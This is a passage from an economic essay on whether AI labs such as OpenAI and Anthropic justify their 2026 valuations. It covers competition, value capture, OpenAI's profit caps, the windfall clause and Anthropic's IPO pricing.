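When several labs can win, their chances of winning can add up to more than 100%. Three labs could each have a 50% chance of being among the winners, but each would then get only part of the prize. If the three always succeed or fail together and split $20 trillion equally, each lab's expected payoff is about $3.3 trillion, and the total is still $10 trillion.

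But the total will probably shrink, because labs selling similar models undercut each other. If competition halved the owners' combined profit, the limit for all present labs combined would fall to $5 trillion, or $1 trillion for each of five equal labs. Anthropic's price would then be about twice what this argument could support, and OpenAI's would also be too high. OpenAI wrote in 2025 of a world with "many great AGI companies".

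### Whether early leaders last

Today's leaders' share of the 50% depends on how long early leads last. In web search, the first leads did not last. AltaVista, Lycos, Excite and Yahoo were all well known by 1997. An investor who bought every one of them would have been right that search would be hugely valuable, but would have owned none of Google, which was founded in 1998. The internet company CMGI paid about $2.3 billion for most of AltaVista in 1999. Four years later, a rival bought AltaVista for about $140 million.

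Google's lead in search has lasted more than two decades. The quality of its results explains part of this, but Google also paid Apple and others to make it the default search engine, spending over $26 billion in 2021 alone. A US judge ruled in 2024 that it had illegally maintained a monopoly.

The leading social network also changed early on. News Corp bought MySpace's parent company in 2005 for $580 million, Facebook overtook MySpace within about four years, and News Corp sold it in 2011 for roughly $35 million. By contrast, Amazon pioneered cloud computing in 2006 and was still the largest provider in 2025. Moving a company's software from one cloud to another is slow and expensive, whereas anyone could try a new search engine in seconds. Three markets don't prove much, but they suggest looking at how easily a lab's customers can leave.

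A business that uses a model through an API can often switch to a rival's with modest changes to its code, although switching gets harder once the business has built a lab's agents into its daily work.

The technical lead changed hands often in 2025. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. Google's Gemini 3 did so well in November that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

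The lead in valuation changed in 2026. OpenAI was worth $157 billion in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and Anthropic about $60 billion early the next year, but Anthropic's valuation had passed OpenAI's by May 2026. Investors who backed OpenAI as the clear leader in 2024 still did very well, since its valuation rose about eightfold in two years, before accounting for dilution. So far, losing the lead has cost investors much less in AI than it did in search.

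Most of these changes were among a few companies that already existed in 2023, and some contenders had dropped out. Fortune described Character.AI, a chatbot startup, as the latest to give up making its own models. Google had reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a licence to its technology and hired its founders, so its backers did not lose everything. The cost of training may give today's leaders a protection from newcomers that AltaVista lacked.

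Betting on several labs doesn't protect investors from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In late 2026 the best of these were Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. Open-weight models limit what a leading lab can charge, because customers will pay only for the advantage of having a model some months ahead. If an open-weight model were the first to reach AGI, much of the benefit might go to its users, and no shareholder would collect a $20 trillion prize.

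### Investors on both sides

Investors increasingly back several labs. Venture firms used to avoid funding direct competitors, since a firm that advises one company could pass its secrets to another. But at least 95 investors had put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic by September 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. WIRED had earlier counted about 90 in *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides*, which was 42% of OpenAI's investors and roughly a third of Anthropic's.

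The 95 include Peter Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, although Thiel advises backing only a few companies. They also include Gerstner's Altimeter, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever (Bloomberg Law, *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle*, 2026). Sequoia has backed xAI as well. Coatue co-led an Anthropic round in early 2026 and helped lead OpenAI's autumn round (Dina, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, 2026). OpenAI lowered its target valuation during that round, so its backers cared about price.

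The Inquirer reported that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also hold stakes in both labs. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) interprets the big technology companies' stakes as hedges in case their own AI work falls behind.

OpenAI had tried to prevent some of this. Tong, Cai and Hu reported for Reuters that while raising $6.6 billion in October 2024, it asked investors not to fund five companies. Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence were rival model developers. The other two were Perplexity, a search startup, and Glean, which makes search tools for businesses. The request wasn't legally binding, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024).

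Altman later described a narrower policy in court. Storyboard18's *Sequoia backs Anthropic in massive funding round despite AI portfolio conflicts* reported that investors with access to OpenAI's confidential information could lose it if they made "non-passive" investments in competitors. Some investors asked first. Sound Ventures, which already owned part of OpenAI, got permission from both Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, before it invested in Anthropic. If OpenAI hoped to cut off its rivals' funding, the attempt failed, since Anthropic later raised more than $130 billion before its listing.

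### Whether shared owners soften the race

Investors who own several labs might prefer them to compete less. Economists call this the common-ownership hypothesis. Suppose a lab can spend $2 billion to release a model sooner and take $10 billion of profit from a rival, for a net gain of $8 billion. Someone who owns 1% of only the first lab gains $80 million, but someone who owns 1% of both loses $20 million and would rather the lab didn't hurry.

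The best-known evidence comes from airlines. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that common ownership, largely by big fund managers, had raised US fares by 3% to 7% on the average route. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this in 2022. They found that the link with fares came from the airlines' market shares, which were part of the measure of common ownership, rather than from who owned the airlines. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson also found that breakfast cereal prices fitted ordinary competition better than competition weakened by common ownership.

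Another dispute is over how the owners would influence the companies, since fund managers rarely tell an airline what to charge. Supporters of the hypothesis reply that owners can leave executives with weak incentives to fight for market share without giving orders, for instance by tying executives' pay less closely to the company's results.

Venture investors in AI labs seem badly placed to do either. Menlo, Lightspeed and Iconiq each own only around 1% of Anthropic or a little more, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026). By contrast, Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook at Facebook's IPO and had a partner on its board. Anthropic's founders and its trust hold most of the power over the company, so small shareholders would struggle to slow it down even if they agreed to try. Large technology companies have more influence, but they sell chips and computing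 power to both labs, and a slower race would reduce their sales.

Diversified funding could instead keep more labs in the race. If every investor had to choose one lab, many would choose the apparent leader, and the other labs would have to raise money from the remaining investors. An investor who owned all the labs might prefer to fund only one and save the cost of the rest. But 95 separate investors with small stakes have no way to agree on this. Each can reasonably buy a little of every lab as insurance, and together they may fund more labs than any of them would have chosen, which could make the race riskier.

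The number of shared investors doesn't show how much money they have given the labs, though. Some of the 95 bought their shares from employees or earlier backers, so the labs received no new money. Competition also shows little sign of softening so far. WIRED described the two companies as fighting over workers, customers and public attention, and as taking opposite sides on policy proposals.

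## How much of the value investors could keep

An investor who owned part of every lab would be sure to own part of the winner, but would still benefit only from the value that customers, suppliers and governments left as profit. Economists call the owners' share of a technology's value "value capture", and it can be tiny even when the technology is very successful.

Suppose a company pays $100 in wages for a piece of work. A lab does it for $10 and spends $8 on chips, power and everything else. If the worker finds an equally useful job, the world is $92 better off. The customer keeps $90 of that gain and the lab's owners keep $2, or about 2.2%. If a rival then forces the price down to $8.50, the world still gains $92, but the owners' share falls to about 0.5%.

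### Nordhaus's estimate

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in US business outside farming kept about 2.2% of the gains from new technology between 1948 and 2001. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, explains his method. When a company finds a cheaper way to make something, either its profit rises or its price falls. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept 7% of the gain in the first year, and that their profit then shrank by 20% a year as patents ran out and competitors copied the idea or improved on it.

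The gain to everyone else lasts much longer. If it lasts forever, and future gains count for 9% less with each year of waiting, the innovator's share of the total is

0.07 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20) ≈ 2.2%

The estimate includes only profit above the normal return on capital. Shareholders in innovative companies also earned the normal return, but that return alone doesn't justify an extraordinarily high share price.

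Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, used his model to examine the internet boom. If technology companies could have kept 90% of the gains from their rising productivity, their value should have grown by about $6 trillion, which is close to what happened between 1995 and 2000. With his own estimates, it should have grown by $400 billion. He blamed the bubble on the alchemist fallacy, which is presumably named after an alchemist who learns to make gold and forgets that gold will become cheap once others learn the recipe.

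If the owners of an AGI worth Sergey's quadrillion dollars kept 2.2% of that value, they would get $22 trillion. If that arrived in 2040, it would be worth about $5.8 trillion today at a 10% discount rate. That is well short of the $16 trillion prize needed to justify OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations if there is a 50% chance that one of today's labs wins.

Investors could keep a larger or smaller share of AI's value than average. Drug companies can keep a large part of the gains from a patented medicine, while nobody can own a better understanding of the weather. Nordhaus suspected that internet companies kept even less than average, because imitators were quick and information is easy to copy. Both seem true of AI. But *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons to expect a few companies to dominate. Serving one more customer costs little, and data from one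 task can improve a model at others. Automation may also move income from workers to the owners of capital, although those owners could be landlords or chipmakers rather than a lab's shareholders.

### Competition between similar models

AGI could become a commodity like wheat, which people can hardly do without but which makes few farmers rich, because one farm's wheat is much like another's. The leading labs use similar chips and much of the same training data, so their models differ largely in software. Once an AI can improve its own software, every lab that has such an AI can search for better methods, and they may all end up with about equally good ones. Customers would then choose the cheapest model, and the price would fall to little more than the cost of running it.

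This argument applies only once rivals have caught up. A lab with a six-month lead could earn a great deal in those six months. It could also use its AI instead of selling access to it, for example to design medicines and patent them. The patents would prevent rivals from selling the same medicines, even if their models were similar.

The price of using AI models fell quickly in 2026. In June, OpenAI announced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at $1 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads). Five weeks later, it cut the price by 80%. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, noted that without the cut Luna would have offered worse value than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. In September, Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other. By October, Phillips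 (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, was citing the general fall in token prices as a reason to doubt that demand for computing power is unlimited.

Lower prices don't necessarily mean lower profits, because running a model also gets cheaper. But revenue can still grow much more slowly than use. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites data from the cloud platform Vercel, where OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled from June to July 2026 while the value of those tokens at published prices rose only about 15%. The average price per token therefore fell by roughly 40%, perhaps because customers had moved to smaller models.

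Open-weight models push prices down even when few customers use them (Patience, 2026, *Edition 15*). In October, Meta gave away the weights of a large model that runs on two desktop computers. Peterson adds that anyone running an open model still needs computing power and private data, and that companies may stop giving away their best models once they catch up with the leaders.

### How much a few labs could keep

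How far competition cuts profit depends on whether the labs compete on price or on computing capacity. If two labs sell identical models and both have spare computing power, each gains by slightly undercutting the other until the price reaches cost. But if each lab first decides how much computing power to build, and the price then settles where customers use all of it, no lab would want to build so much that its profit disappeared. Economists call this result a Cournot equilibrium.

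In the simplest version, n identical labs have the same constant cost per unit and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Together the labs' owners keep

2 / (n + 2)

of the total gain. That is 67% for a single lab, 40% for three and 17% for ten. The labs have to pay for training out of this, but even ten of them would start with far more than 2.2%. The shortage of chips makes this model plausible for the most capable systems, while the price of Luna looks more like undercutting.

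Amodei appealed to the same theory in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expected three or four companies to survive, as in cloud computing, because a newcomer would need perhaps $100 billion and rare skills, and its arrival would make the market less profitable. He also thought AI models differed from one another more than cloud services do. In his simplified example, a lab buys $100 billion of computing power, uses half to earn $150 billion from customers and half to train new models, and makes a $50 billion profit.

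Patel objected that a lab that stopped training would lose its advantage within months, so its profit depended on staying ahead forever. Amodei replied that training costs would eventually level off. He conceded that if AI models could build other AI models, the ability might spread until nobody had an advantage in anything, though he expected that to be a long way off.

Amodei predicted trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030 but said profit margins in such industries "are not astronomical, but they're not zero". This is a case for a very valuable company, but it gives investors no reason to ignore the share price.

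### Customers who stay and labs that pull ahead

Labs could also keep their profits if customers find it hard to leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note, argued that a lead on benchmarks halves in six to 12 months but that switching costs last. Large companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into the systems they use to test software and comply with regulations. In May, Anthropic had 57% of the coding work at Rippling, a software company with hundreds of engineers, and OpenAI had 16%. But The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reported that the positions had since reversed as OpenAI undercut Anthropic. One company is weak evidence, but Rippling is the kind of customer PitchBook expected to stay.

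Popular products also supply data. A lab that sees which suggestions programmers accept can train a better coding model, which attracts more programmers. If the underlying models became identical, this data advantage might be most of what a lab could still charge for.

AI self-improvement can be used to argue both for and against lasting profits. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace, and the leading lab might use it to stay ahead permanently. But if progress then hit a limit that applied to every lab, such as the number of chips, the followers would reach the same limit a little later. The leader's profits would last only if it kept progressing and rivals couldn't copy its progress.

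### What suppliers take

When labs compete hard for customers, suppliers of the scarce things they all need, currently chips, data centers and electricity, can charge them more. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reported that Anthropic expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure. About $448 billion of that would be spent before the end of 2030, an average of over $100 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate.

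Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter. Rubio-Licht attributed this largely to computing costs, but net losses are a poor measure of how much money goes to suppliers. According to Peterson, about $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion loss in 2025 was a non-cash accounting charge, and Mowshowitz calculated that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. OpenAI looks weaker. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, but it was still far from profitable, according to a report relayed by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

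Cloud companies make money from Anthropic in several ways. Almost half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through their online marketplaces, which kept about 16% of those sales, according to Peterson. They also rent Anthropic its computing power, own some of its shares and sell competing models. Amazon and Google shareholders may therefore profit from Anthropic's success even if Anthropic's own shareholders don't.

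Peterson also calculated the revenue the labs would need to justify their valuations. At $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, close to what investors paid in late 2026, the two would need combined revenue of $5.4 trillion a year within ten years, about 4.5% of today's world output. That assumes a 15% discount rate and that a quarter of revenue is eventually left after all costs, taxes and investment. With a 10% discount rate and 40% left over, they would need $1.4 trillion a year, or about 1.2% of today's world output.

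In the calculations for the lower valuations of spring 2026, about three quarters of the labs' value came from cash earned after the tenth year. When Peterson halved that later value, the revenue needed in year ten rose by about 63%. A lab that made large profits for ten years and then lost its advantage would disappoint investors who had paid these prices.

Labs could also earn such sums in ways other than selling access to models, but these alternatives are small so far. OpenAI's GPT-5 helped the biotech company Ginkgo cut the cost of producing one protein system by 40%. Ginkgo then began selling a product based on the work, and neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share. A consulting business as large as Accenture would supply only about 3% of the yearly cash either lab would need, even at the spring valuations and a 15% discount rate.

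### Governments, catastrophe and money

A government can tax any profit, however large, or take the whole company. Sergey argues that no government would let one company's shareholders keep more than 99% of the world's wealth. They might become rich, but "not quadrillion dollars rich". Voters who tolerate a company that earns $100 billion may not tolerate one that earns more than their government collects in taxes. The share owners can keep is therefore likely to shrink as the prize grows, so if the prize becomes a thousand times larger, its value to them may grow by much less than that.

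An investor comparing a lab with other investments should count only the futures in which money is still useful, because a catastrophe that killed everyone, or a change that made money useless, would make a savings account as worthless as the lab's shares. On Sergey's odds, and if nothing else goes wrong, money is still useful in all of the 30% of futures without AGI by 2040 and in 72% of the rest (an 80% chance of survival times a 90% chance that money still matters), or about 80% of all futures. The lab pays off in 2% of all futures, which is 2.5% of those in which money is useful. This correction applies only to the investor's return. If funding a lab makes catastrophe more likely, everyone else also bears that risk but gets none of the profit.

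Money could also remain useful but matter less. If AI made food, housing and medicine almost free, shareholders might have little left to buy except things that nobody can make more of, such as townhouses in Manhattan. Some investors may be content with that, because living in a much richer world with far better medicine would benefit them more than any dividend. But they would get those benefits without owning shares, unless their own money determined whether that world came about. AI shares could also serve as insurance against losing a job, because people would need income from capital more than they do now if AI destroyed wages without making everyone rich.

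### The 2% calculation

Sergey's 2% is the product of the guessed chances of AGI by 2040, of a given lab winning, of human survival, of money still mattering and of owners keeping enough:

0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 2%

The last guess is the weakest, and Sergey admits it is a matter of "vibes". Sergey treats value capture as all or nothing, though owners could keep any fraction, and doesn't define the payoff. Sergey calls the bet favourable if AGI is worth far more than the world's yearly output, but has just argued that shareholders wouldn't be allowed to keep anything like that much. If they could keep $20 trillion, a 2% chance of it in 2040 would be worth about $105 billion today, less than a tenth of either big lab's valuation. The calculation also undervalues labs in one respect, because it assigns no value to a lab that misses AGI but builds a good software business.

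Multiplying the factors is correct only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true. The 20% chance of extinction is a middling figure among estimates by people Sergey considers reasonable, and some of them may already have allowed for the chance that AGI never arrives. If they had all put that chance at 30%, the risk once AGI exists would be 0.2/0.7, or 29%, and the result would fall to 1.8%.

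Survival and value capture probably also depend on each other. Suppose two kinds of future are equally likely. In one, governments control AI tightly, so humanity has a 95% chance of surviving but owners have only a 5% chance of keeping enough. In the other, governments leave the labs alone, so the chance of survival is 65% and the chance of owners keeping enough is 35%. Survival still averages 80% and value capture 20%, but the result is 1.7%. If good government instead protected both people and property, so that the 95% chance of survival came with the 35% chance of keeping enough, and the 65% with the 5%, the result would be 2.3%.

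Changing the guesses themselves matters more. Lowering the chance of survival from 80% to 50% reduces the result to 1.3%. Lowering the chance of keeping enough from 20% to 5% reduces it to 0.5%, and doing both reduces it to 0.3%. Raising the two chances to 95% and 50% gives 6%. An investor could defend any of these guesses, and the results differ by a factor of about 20.

### OpenAI's profit cap

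When OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, it wrote a cap on each investor's returns into its contracts and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for the first round at 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. It expected to set lower multiples later, as the risk fell. The paperwork investors signed began with a warning, in a large purple box, that the company's mission came before their returns.

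OpenAI's operating agreement warned investors that the company might never make a profit. It said it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

In the unbounded-payoff argument, a large enough prize makes up for bad odds, but a cap on returns prevents this. If the lab pays its cap of M times the investment with probability p and otherwise nothing, each dollar has an expected payoff of p × M, however large the prize is. With a cap of 100 and no discounting, the investor needs at least a 1% chance of success to break even. The share price may still not matter, because someone who pays twice as much per share also gets 100 times their money if the prize is big enough.

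Later investors negotiated their caps individually, and Altman said in 2021 that these were single-digit multiples of the investment. With a cap of eight times the investment, an investor needs at least a 12.5% chance of success to break even on average, or about 32% if the money takes ten years to arrive and the discount rate is 10%. In 2023, news outlets reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI didn't confirm. Such a cap would grow faster than the 10% discount rate, so its present value would rise without limit the longer the investor waited, as in Durand's formula for growth stocks.

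OpenAI announced the end of the caps in May 2025, when some investors had already made part of their funding conditional on a restructuring. Altman wrote in a letter that the capped structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not with many strong companies (OpenAI, 2025). This is reasonable up to a point, since a company with strong rivals is less likely to earn enough to reach a cap, but a cap that is never reached costs investors nothing. Altman's other reason was that the new form would be easier to understand (Fortune, 2025), and a company whose investors all have different caps is hard to value.

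Early backers had the most to gain. In a May 2025 column republished by Advisor Perspectives, Parmy Olson of Bloomberg suggested that some of them might already be approaching 100 times their money at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank was buying at that valuation, so a 100-fold cap would have limited its gains only if OpenAI became worth $30 trillion or more. A fivefold cap would have taken effect at about $1.5 trillion, not far above OpenAI's valuation in November 2026.

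The restructuring closed in October 2025. All shareholders now own ordinary stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received its 26% stake in place of its right to everything above the caps. Which arrangement is better for the Foundation depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose the old caps had added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps and would now receive $260 billion. If it paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion and would now receive $2.6 trillion.

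The Foundation kept a claim to some of the extra value if OpenAI becomes extremely successful. It will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number will increase with the price. OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion at the time, so without dilution its valuation would have to exceed $5 trillion. The other shareholders would still keep part of any increase in value beyond that point, so their possible gains no longer have a fixed limit.

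### The windfall clause

O’Keefe and colleagues proposed a promise that any AI company could make. A company that signed a windfall clause would donate part of its profit for the benefit of humanity if that profit became enormous compared with world output. They offered these rates as an illustration:

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this band that the company donates |
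|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

At today's world output of roughly $120 trillion, donations would begin once profit passed $120 billion a year and become substantial above $1.2 trillion. A company with profit equal to 2% of world output would donate about 10% of that profit, and one with profit equal to 10% would donate about 18%. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% band.

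Unlike OpenAI's cap, the clause takes at most half of each extra dollar. If the prize were unlimited, the owners' share would be too, so an investor who reasons from an unbounded payoff could accept the clause and still pay any price.

Signing a profit-sharing clause could make the owners richer. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that governments would be less likely to seize or heavily tax a company that had already promised to share its profit. For owners with a 20% chance of keeping their profit, a clause that costs them a tenth of it breaks even on average if signing raises that chance to just over 22%.

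The proposal's legal argument is weaker under unbounded-payoff reasoning. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that US company directors may sign the clause because profits large enough to trigger it are so unlikely that the expected cost to shareholders is low. But if nearly all of a lab's expected value comes from that unlikely case, the clause could cost shareholders almost half of what they think their shares are worth.

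## What capital flows and valuations show

The prices investors pay for AI labs are some evidence of how they reason. An investor who thought that price hardly mattered would pay about as much for a lab whose revenue had stalled as for one whose revenue had doubled, and would keep buying when interest rates rose. An investor who expected a good return from a growing software business would pay less for the stalled lab and stop buying when rates rose. The amounts invested are weaker evidence, since any popular investment attracts a lot of money.

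### Where the money comes from

By industry counts, startups worldwide raised somewhat more than $400 billion in 2025, and about half of it went to AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI then raised $217 billion between February and May 2026, Anthropic in rounds of $30 billion and $65 billion and OpenAI in a single round of $122 billion. Anthropic's IPO in November raised about $79 billion more, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

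Amazon and Nvidia, which are also OpenAI's suppliers, promised $80 billion of its $122 billion in funding, though people often call all of this money venture funding. The concentration of funding in two labs therefore partly reflects the strategy of a few very large companies, not just venture capitalists' pursuit of enormous returns.

Those large companies spend far more on their own data centers and chips than they invest in labs. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta's combined capital spending was about $410 billion in 2025. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) puts the biggest cloud companies' capital spending at around 2% of GDP a year, which for the United States is more than $600 billion. Meta alone expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Meta had raised the low end of that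 forecast in every quarterly report since January, when it was $115 billion.

Labs have also promised to buy computing power for years ahead. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments may reflect the high price of buying at short notice rather than the expectation of an unlimited prize. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, mainly because it had to buy computing power at short notice. According to its prospectus, such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals. Given that difference, a company that expects to keep growing would want long contracts whatever it believed about AGI.

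More of the money for AI is now borrowed. Big technology companies used to pay for their investments out of profits and had less debt than other firms, but by 2025 their capital spending had outgrown their spare cash. Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS found that private credit funds had lent AI-related companies more than $200 billion, up from almost nothing about a decade earlier. These loans had grown from under 1% of all private credit to nearly 8%, and they thought the total could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

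Lenders get no share of a huge success, so the unbounded-payoff argument gives them no reason to lend. The argument could still affect lending indirectly, because a lender may feel safe when a borrower's shareholders are willing to put in more money. But the more the build-out depends on loans, the less of its funding the argument can explain directly.

### A circular deal

Oreskovic reported that when Anthropic listed, seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares. Some of that money will come back to them as sales, because Google rents computing power to Anthropic and Nvidia makes chips that labs use.

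Suppose a chipmaker buys $1 billion of a lab's shares, and the lab spends the whole $1 billion on chips that cost the chipmaker $400 million to make. The chipmaker gets its money back, so the shares have cost it only $400 million. It profits if they are worth more than that, so it can afford to pay up to two and a half times what it thinks they are worth.

That discount is real only if the chipmaker couldn't have sold the chips to someone else. Roytburg reported that Nvidia had quarterly revenue of $96 billion in the summer of 2026 and expected $108 billion in the next quarter. If other customers would have paid full price for the same chips, Nvidia gave up $1 billion of sales for every $1 billion of shares, as an outside investor would have given up $1 billion in cash. Circular deals should therefore worry investors most when chips are plentiful.

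In Anthropic's case, the partners paid the same $83 a share as everyone else, and outsiders bought about three times as much as the partners did. The partners' $26 billion is only 3% of what Anthropic has promised to spend. Circular investment may have reassured other buyers, but customers will have to pay for most of the computing.

### Anthropic's listing price

Reports of Anthropic's value at its listing range from $1.2 trillion to more than $2 trillion. Most of them are correct, but they differ because they refer to different moments and count different shares.

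Two days before trading began, Anthropic said in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Anthropic and existing shareholders sold about 980 million at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. On November 19, the first day of trading, the share price briefly implied a value above $2 trillion. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, put the total raised at about $81 billion. Oreskovic's figure of $79 billion leaves out the roughly 24 million shares that existing shareholders sold, since Anthropic got none of that money.

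The lowest valuation comes from counting fewer shares. Using the next morning's price of $91.24, Reuters valued the company at $1.2 trillion on existing shares and about $1.7 trillion "fully diluted". The second figure includes shares the company is likely to issue later, for example to employees who hold options. It is better for judging how much the company has to earn, because the new shareholders will also share the profits.

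Anthropic's share price fell as low as $73.85 the following week and closed at $106.45 on November 30, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports a close of $119.68 a few days later, which values the company at about $2.16 trillion fully diluted. On December 4 the price reached $124.17 but had fallen to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m., according to the Chinese business paper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

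### Valuation and revenue

The labs' valuations have followed current sales fairly closely, which they would have no particular reason to do if they were based on a vast and distant payoff. The table divides each valuation by annualized revenue at about the same date. Revenue figures up to May come from PitchBook. Later figures come from the research firm Sacra for Anthropic and from *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) for OpenAI.

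| Date (2026) | Lab | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| March | OpenAI | $852 billion | $25–33 billion | 26–34 |
| May | Anthropic | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November, offer price | Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | $80 billion | 19 |
| November | OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |
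| Early December | Anthropic | $2.16 trillion | $80 billion (October) | 27 |

Between February and the listing, Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled while its annualized revenue grew almost sixfold, so investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue in November than in February. Revenue growth is enough to explain the whole rise in valuation, but it can't explain why the ratio of valuation to revenue was already so high in February. It also can't explain the 44% jump from the offer price to early December, when little new information about sales had come out.

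The two labs' revenues are harder to compare because the labs count sales through partners differently. Anthropic sells many of its models through Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It records the full amount the customer pays as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as a marketing expense, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI normally leaves out its partners' share. Press reports in September put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion, but that figure counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. OpenAI's usual method gives $50 billion, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026).

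Whether OpenAI or Anthropic looked more expensive to investors in November depends on how the labs count partner sales. If both count them in full, investors were paying about 18 times revenue for OpenAI and 19 times for Anthropic at its offer price. If both leave out the partners' share, the ratios are 25 for OpenAI and about 20 for Anthropic, assuming cloud companies still keep 16% of about half of Anthropic's sales.

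A few labs have valuations that their revenue can't explain. PitchBook listed Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion with no revenue, and xAI at $250 billion, or 78 times its revenue. Investors in these companies were betting much more purely on what AI might become. But even xAI's valuation was only about a quarter of Anthropic's at the time, and Safe Superintelligence's was about a thirtieth.

### What the listing price requires

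Bankers preparing Anthropic's listing worked from a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028, according to *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (Wang, 2026). They chose a multiple of that revenue by looking at companies such as Palantir, Cloudflare and SpaceX. Valuing young software companies on revenue is common, though looking two years ahead is less so. Buyers paid nearly eight times the 2028 forecast at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

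A multiple of revenue leaves open how much profit the company must eventually make. PitchBook worked that out in June for the $965 billion valuation, with the same formula that Durand used for growth stocks, D / (r − g). Here D is free cash flow, the cash left after all costs, taxes and investment. PitchBook assumed that investors want 12% a year and that growth settles at 3% from 2030. If Anthropic had free cash flow of $135 billion in 2030, it would then be worth

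$135 billion / (0.12 − 0.03) = $1.5 trillion

Discounting that for four years at 12% gives about $950 billion today. PitchBook's range was $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow, which meant revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion if the company kept 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash.

The same steps apply to the listing price. A company worth $1.5 trillion in 2026 has to be worth $2.36 trillion in 2030 to return 12% a year, and free cash flow equal to 9% of that value would be $212 billion. To generate that much, Anthropic would need roughly $610 billion to $710 billion of revenue in 2030, about eight times its annualized revenue in October 2026 and more than three times the 2028 forecast.

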